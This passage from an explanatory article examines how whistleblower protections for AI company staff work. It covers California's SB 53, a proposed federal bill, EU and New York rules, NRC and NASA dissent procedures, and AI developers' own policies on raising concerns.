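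SB 53 avoids the extreme version of this mistake because covered employees can report catastrophic dangers even when no rule has been broken. But for smaller dangers, and for everyone outside the safety team, protection still depends heavily on what the company promised. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which adds to the incentive to promise little.

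There is still good reason to protect reports of broken promises as well as reports of danger, because an employee can usually prove that the company skipped a test more easily than that skipping it was dangerous.

### One memo's route through the channel

A large developer must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting a catastrophic danger anonymously. It must give the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

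Suppose a researcher on the safety team files a report on 11 January 2027 about a model due out on 1 March. In 6 of 50 attempts with slightly reworded requests, the model gave him expert-level help with making a virus more contagious. He asks the company to delay the release until it has fixed the safeguards.

| Date | What happens | Who can no longer deny notice |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The researcher files his report | The compliance manager who runs the channel |
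| 20 January | She asks the head of testing to repeat the attempts | The head of testing |
| 11 February | She tells the researcher that the new tests confirmed his result | Nobody new, but the company has now confirmed the danger in writing |
| 1 March | The company releases the model on schedule | Nobody new |
| 31 March | The company sends the quarterly report to its officers and directors | The chief executive, the other officers and the directors |

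If terrorists use the model in the middle of March, the chief executive can truthfully say that nobody had told her. If they use it in May, she cannot, because she has had the report for weeks and could have withdrawn the model. (If the company had published the model's weights, withdrawing it would no longer have been possible.)

The company itself is exposed sooner, because it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases the model. If the summary calls the safeguards sound, the February update is strong evidence that the statement was misleading, and the company would struggle to use SB 53's exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith.

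In this example the officers and directors learned of the danger a month after the release, but they could have learned of it much later. SB 53 does not define a quarter. If the term means a calendar quarter, a company could send one report on 2 January and the next on 30 June, so a warning filed on 3 January might take almost six months to reach the board.

Whom the researcher blames also affects who sees his report. If he alleges wrongdoing by the chief executive, the company no longer has to share the report with her. This protects him from the person he has accused, but it also lets her say she never saw the warning. To give her notice through the channel, he would have to describe the danger without accusing her. The head of product may have more say over the release date than most of the board, but he might not receive the quarterly report because he may not be an officer.

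For these reasons the channel does not replace an escalation memo. SB 53 also protects a covered employee who reports a catastrophic danger to "a person with authority over the covered employee", which includes a chief executive. The researcher could also email her on 11 January, which would give her notice seven weeks before the launch. He would have to give up his anonymity or send the email from an account that did not identify him.

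### If the company retaliates

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If he shows that his warning was more likely than not a contributing factor, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps considerably when a manager has offered a plausible excuse. If the employee wins, the judge can order the developer to pay his legal fees.

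The employee can also ask for a temporary order before the case is over. The judge must consider the chilling effect on colleagues as well as the harm to the employee, and an appeal does not suspend the order. A researcher removed from a launch review could in principle rejoin it before the launch decision, when his presence would matter most.

An engineer removed after reporting a safety concern would first have to persuade the judge that the removal was retaliation. SB 53 does not define retaliation, and in other employment cases California courts have required an action that materially affects the terms or conditions of someone's job. Losing a promotion would count, but being left out of one meeting probably would not, though a series of exclusions might. An engineer whom the company kept off the safety team before he had reported anything also has no claim under SB 53.

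Anonymity can also make retaliation harder to prove. A company cannot single out an employee for writing a report if it does not know he wrote it. But if a manager guesses and quietly stops inviting him to meetings, he has to prove that the manager knew. The Institute thinks companies will often be able to identify who wrote a report, especially if only a few people can use the channel, and notes that SB 53 does not expressly stop them from trying. It also found that SB 53 lets a covered employee use the channel if he believes in good faith that there is a danger, but protects him from retaliation only if he also has reasonable cause to believe it. An honest researcher with a hunch could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and fired him.

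The public penalties are small. According to the Institute, California can fine a company up to $10,000 for violating whistleblower protections, far less than the $150,000 a true warning cost the executive in the earlier example. The $1 million fines cover false statements, missing documents and failures to follow a published framework, but not a failure to run the channel. A developer could make its channel subject to the larger fine by describing it in its published framework, but it would have little reason to do so.

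### Protection without a channel

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues, would protect many more people than SB 53. It covers contractors and former staff, and it has no casualty threshold. It would protect reports of a violation of federal law, a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, or a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's leaders about foreign spies would probably have counted as a report of a security weakness, though his sharing of a document with outside researchers would not have been protected.

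Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department did not decide it within 180 days. He could get his job back, twice his lost pay, and compensation for other losses. The company could not make him give up these rights in a contract or force him into arbitration first. The bill does not offer rewards for information, as CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* points out.

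The bill would do much less to get a warning to the top. It protects internal reports, but does not require a company to have a reporting channel, answer reports or pass them to its directors. Its definition of danger may also exclude the first report of a problem, because it refers to a *failure to respond*, and the company has not yet had a chance to respond. A court might read the definition broadly enough to include that report. If the company ignores a researcher's first memo, a second would fit the definition well, and the first would help prove that the company had failed to respond.

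Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to close three gaps. The bill would cancel a secrecy agreement only after someone had spoken up and the company had tried to enforce it, but such agreements frighten people who don't know they are unenforceable. The SEC, by contrast, punishes companies just for imposing them, with penalties of up to $18 million in fiscal year 2024. The bill would also leave out unpaid outside testers, even though developers can usually cut off their access to a model. Finally, it does not clearly cover threats to an employee's shares. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing almost $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

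Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. A year later, Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, still showed no action beyond the bill's referral to a Senate committee, even though 22 groups had urged the committee's chairman to support it. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The original bill lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

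Congress could also change what happens in California. *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft, the Great American AI Act, that has its own whistleblower protections but would override certain state AI laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three newer proposals in December, none of which would override stronger state laws. Whistleblowers have not been the main concern in this debate. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to the Senate about the minimum they expected from a federal law, and they listed whistleblower protections only among other measures that deserved attention.

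### Europe and New York

The European Union extended its general whistleblower rules to violations of its AI Act on 2 August 2026. The rules protect anyone who learns of a violation through work, including contractors, volunteers and job applicants, as well as relatives who might suffer at work because of the report. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and tell its author within about three months what they have done. If the author later suffers harm at work, the employer must prove that the report was not the reason.

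In Europe, a report generally has to concern a violation, not just a danger. This restricts staff less than it would in most American states, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. Releasing a model with a known and unaddressed danger may therefore be a violation. But the reporting rules do not require a company to pass reports to its board, so a compliance department could answer an engineer on time without the chief executive ever learning of the report. A researcher in San Francisco would also struggle to rely on these rules, since he would need a European country's employment law to protect him.

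New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report safety incidents to the state, but it has no whistleblower provisions. Staff there rely on the state's general labour law, which protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who report a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Institute notes that a danger to one person can qualify. The email about opioid doses would therefore have a good chance of protection in New York, but almost no chance under California's catastrophe rules.

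| Law | People covered | What they can report | What the company must do with an internal report | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for serious safety risks | Catastrophic risks, violations of SB 53 | Update the author monthly, tell officers and directors quarterly | In force |
| Federal bill | Employees and contractors, past and present | Failure to respond to a serious danger, security weaknesses, violations of federal law | Nothing specified | Not passed |
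| EU rules | Anyone who learns of a violation through work | Violations of the AI Act and many other laws | Answer the author within about three months | In force |
| New York labour law | Employees and individual contractors, past and present | Violations of law, serious dangers to the public | Nothing specified | In force |

### Procedures that require an answer

In all four cases, an executive can receive a warning and never reply. But some organisations require a named person to answer a formal objection. Two of the best-known procedures of this kind belong to American government agencies.

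An employee of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can file a differing professional opinion, which describes the position he is challenging, his objection and what could happen if the agency does nothing. The head of the responsible office appoints a panel, usually of three people, including one from a list the employee has suggested. The panel interviews him, and they agree on a summary of his concerns. It then reports to the head of the office, who must send him a written decision. He can appeal to the agency's most senior staff official. The NRC publishes a short summary of the outcome, and can publish the whole file if the employee agrees and it contains nothing sensitive.

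The non-concurrence process is quicker. The employee writes down why he will not endorse a draft document, the manager responsible for it writes a response, and both go into the record with the draft. The agency can still issue the document.

Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed a differing professional opinion with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2013. He argued that the reactors should shut down until their owner showed that they could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. A panel disagreed, and the NRC rejected his appeal in September 2014. It also published the file, so anyone can now read what he predicted, who overruled him and why. Even with such records, many NRC staff who objected said in surveys that they had suffered for it.

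NASA revised its rules after the space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had hit the shuttle's wing during the launch. While *Columbia* was in orbit, the engineer Rodney Rocha wrote an email protesting managers' refusal to get pictures of the damage. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it to the managers.

Under the present rules, a NASA engineer who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or formally dissent. If he dissents, he and the people he disagrees with write a joint document setting out the facts they agree on, each side's reasoning and what each recommends. They take it to the next level of management and notify the level above that. The manager who decides must record the decision and give it to the dissenter, who can appeal as far as the head of NASA. In an emergency, the two sides can make their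 case aloud and write it up afterwards. The documents go into the project's records, but NASA does not routinely publish them.

The notice to the second level of management is especially useful against an obstructive boss, because even if he rejects the dissent, he can't keep it from his own superior.

In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle *Discovery*, because foam could again break off its tank. The head of NASA, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The two men recorded their objections but did not appeal, since they accepted that the crew would probably be safe. *Discovery* launched on 4 July and returned safely. If it had not, it would have been clear that Griffin had received the warning and how he had judged it.

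A written answer like Griffin's provides evidence of what the person in charge believed, which many of the trials lacked. An executive with poor reasons would find such an answer hard to write. But if she were also liable for what she knew, she might ask a lawyer to draft it, and it might then reveal very little.

### What AI developers have promised their staff

In 2024, after the dispute over Kokotajlo's equity, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. Staff can go to a manager, the legal or human resources department, or an anonymous hotline, and the policy confirms their right to contact the government. As of mid-2025, no other leading AI developer had published its full whistleblowing policy.

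OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 comes closer to a dissent procedure. An internal safety group reviews test results and recommends whether the safeguards are good enough for release. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendation, but the company promises to document the group's reports and the leaders' decisions, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. An executive who releases a model against the recommendation has notice from the group, not just from one engineer. But an engineer who disagrees with the group has no right to a written answer from the executive.

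The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let staff report violations of the policy anonymously to the executive responsible for it, or to the board if the report was about that executive. In it, Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that would discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. That promise goes further than California's SB 53, which protects reports to managers and the authorities but not to the public. But the reporting procedure was for violations of the policy, so it did not clearly cover dangers the policy did not mention, which is the weakness Bullock and Arnold described.

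xAI's 2025 risk framework gives the subject much less space. It refers to protections for employees who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, without describing how someone would raise a concern inside the company. Google and Meta publish codes of conduct that cover misconduct of every kind, from bribery to harassment. They are not designed for an engineer who thinks a lawful product launch is too dangerous.

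### Who runs the channel, and who will see the results

SB 53 lets each developer decide what counts as a reasonable channel. The Institute worries that a company might assign the channel to its own lawyers, who represent the company and not the author, or to an executive whom a report might accuse. If lawyers ran the channel and someone later sued, the company could argue that their investigation was privileged, and perhaps that the reports were too. Even if the judge rejected the claim about the reports, the dispute could delay the plaintiffs for months.

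SB 53 also does not specify how long a company must keep the reports, although it requires developers to keep for five years the unredacted versions of documents they publish with redactions. The monthly updates may help, since they leave the author with something in writing even if the company later deletes his report.

Directors can miss a warning in a busy reporting channel even if no one meant to hide it. Suppose a company receives 80 reports in a quarter, 77 of them about minor or imaginary problems, and sends the directors all 80 in the order they arrived. A director could plausibly say she missed the one about the virus. If staff sort the reports and put the three serious ones first, she can't plausibly say that, but those staff then decide what she will notice.

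An employee who gets nowhere inside the company can go to California's attorney general. Legalfina, a legal reference site, describes the attorney general's whistleblower hotline as confidential, although the Institute says outside channels are not required to be. The larger problem is that, according to the Institute, the attorney general has no clear power to intervene over a danger that breaks no law, and no federal agency has established authority over such dangers. The threat of an outside report is therefore most useful to an author who can identify a violation.

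There is almost no evidence yet about how these rules work in practice. Under SB 53, from January 2027 the attorney general must publish a yearly report with anonymised totals of the warnings his office has reviewed from covered employees. The totals will exclude warnings that staff sent only through their companies' internal channels. Each company's directors will know how many of those there were and what happened to them, but the law does not require them to tell anyone else.
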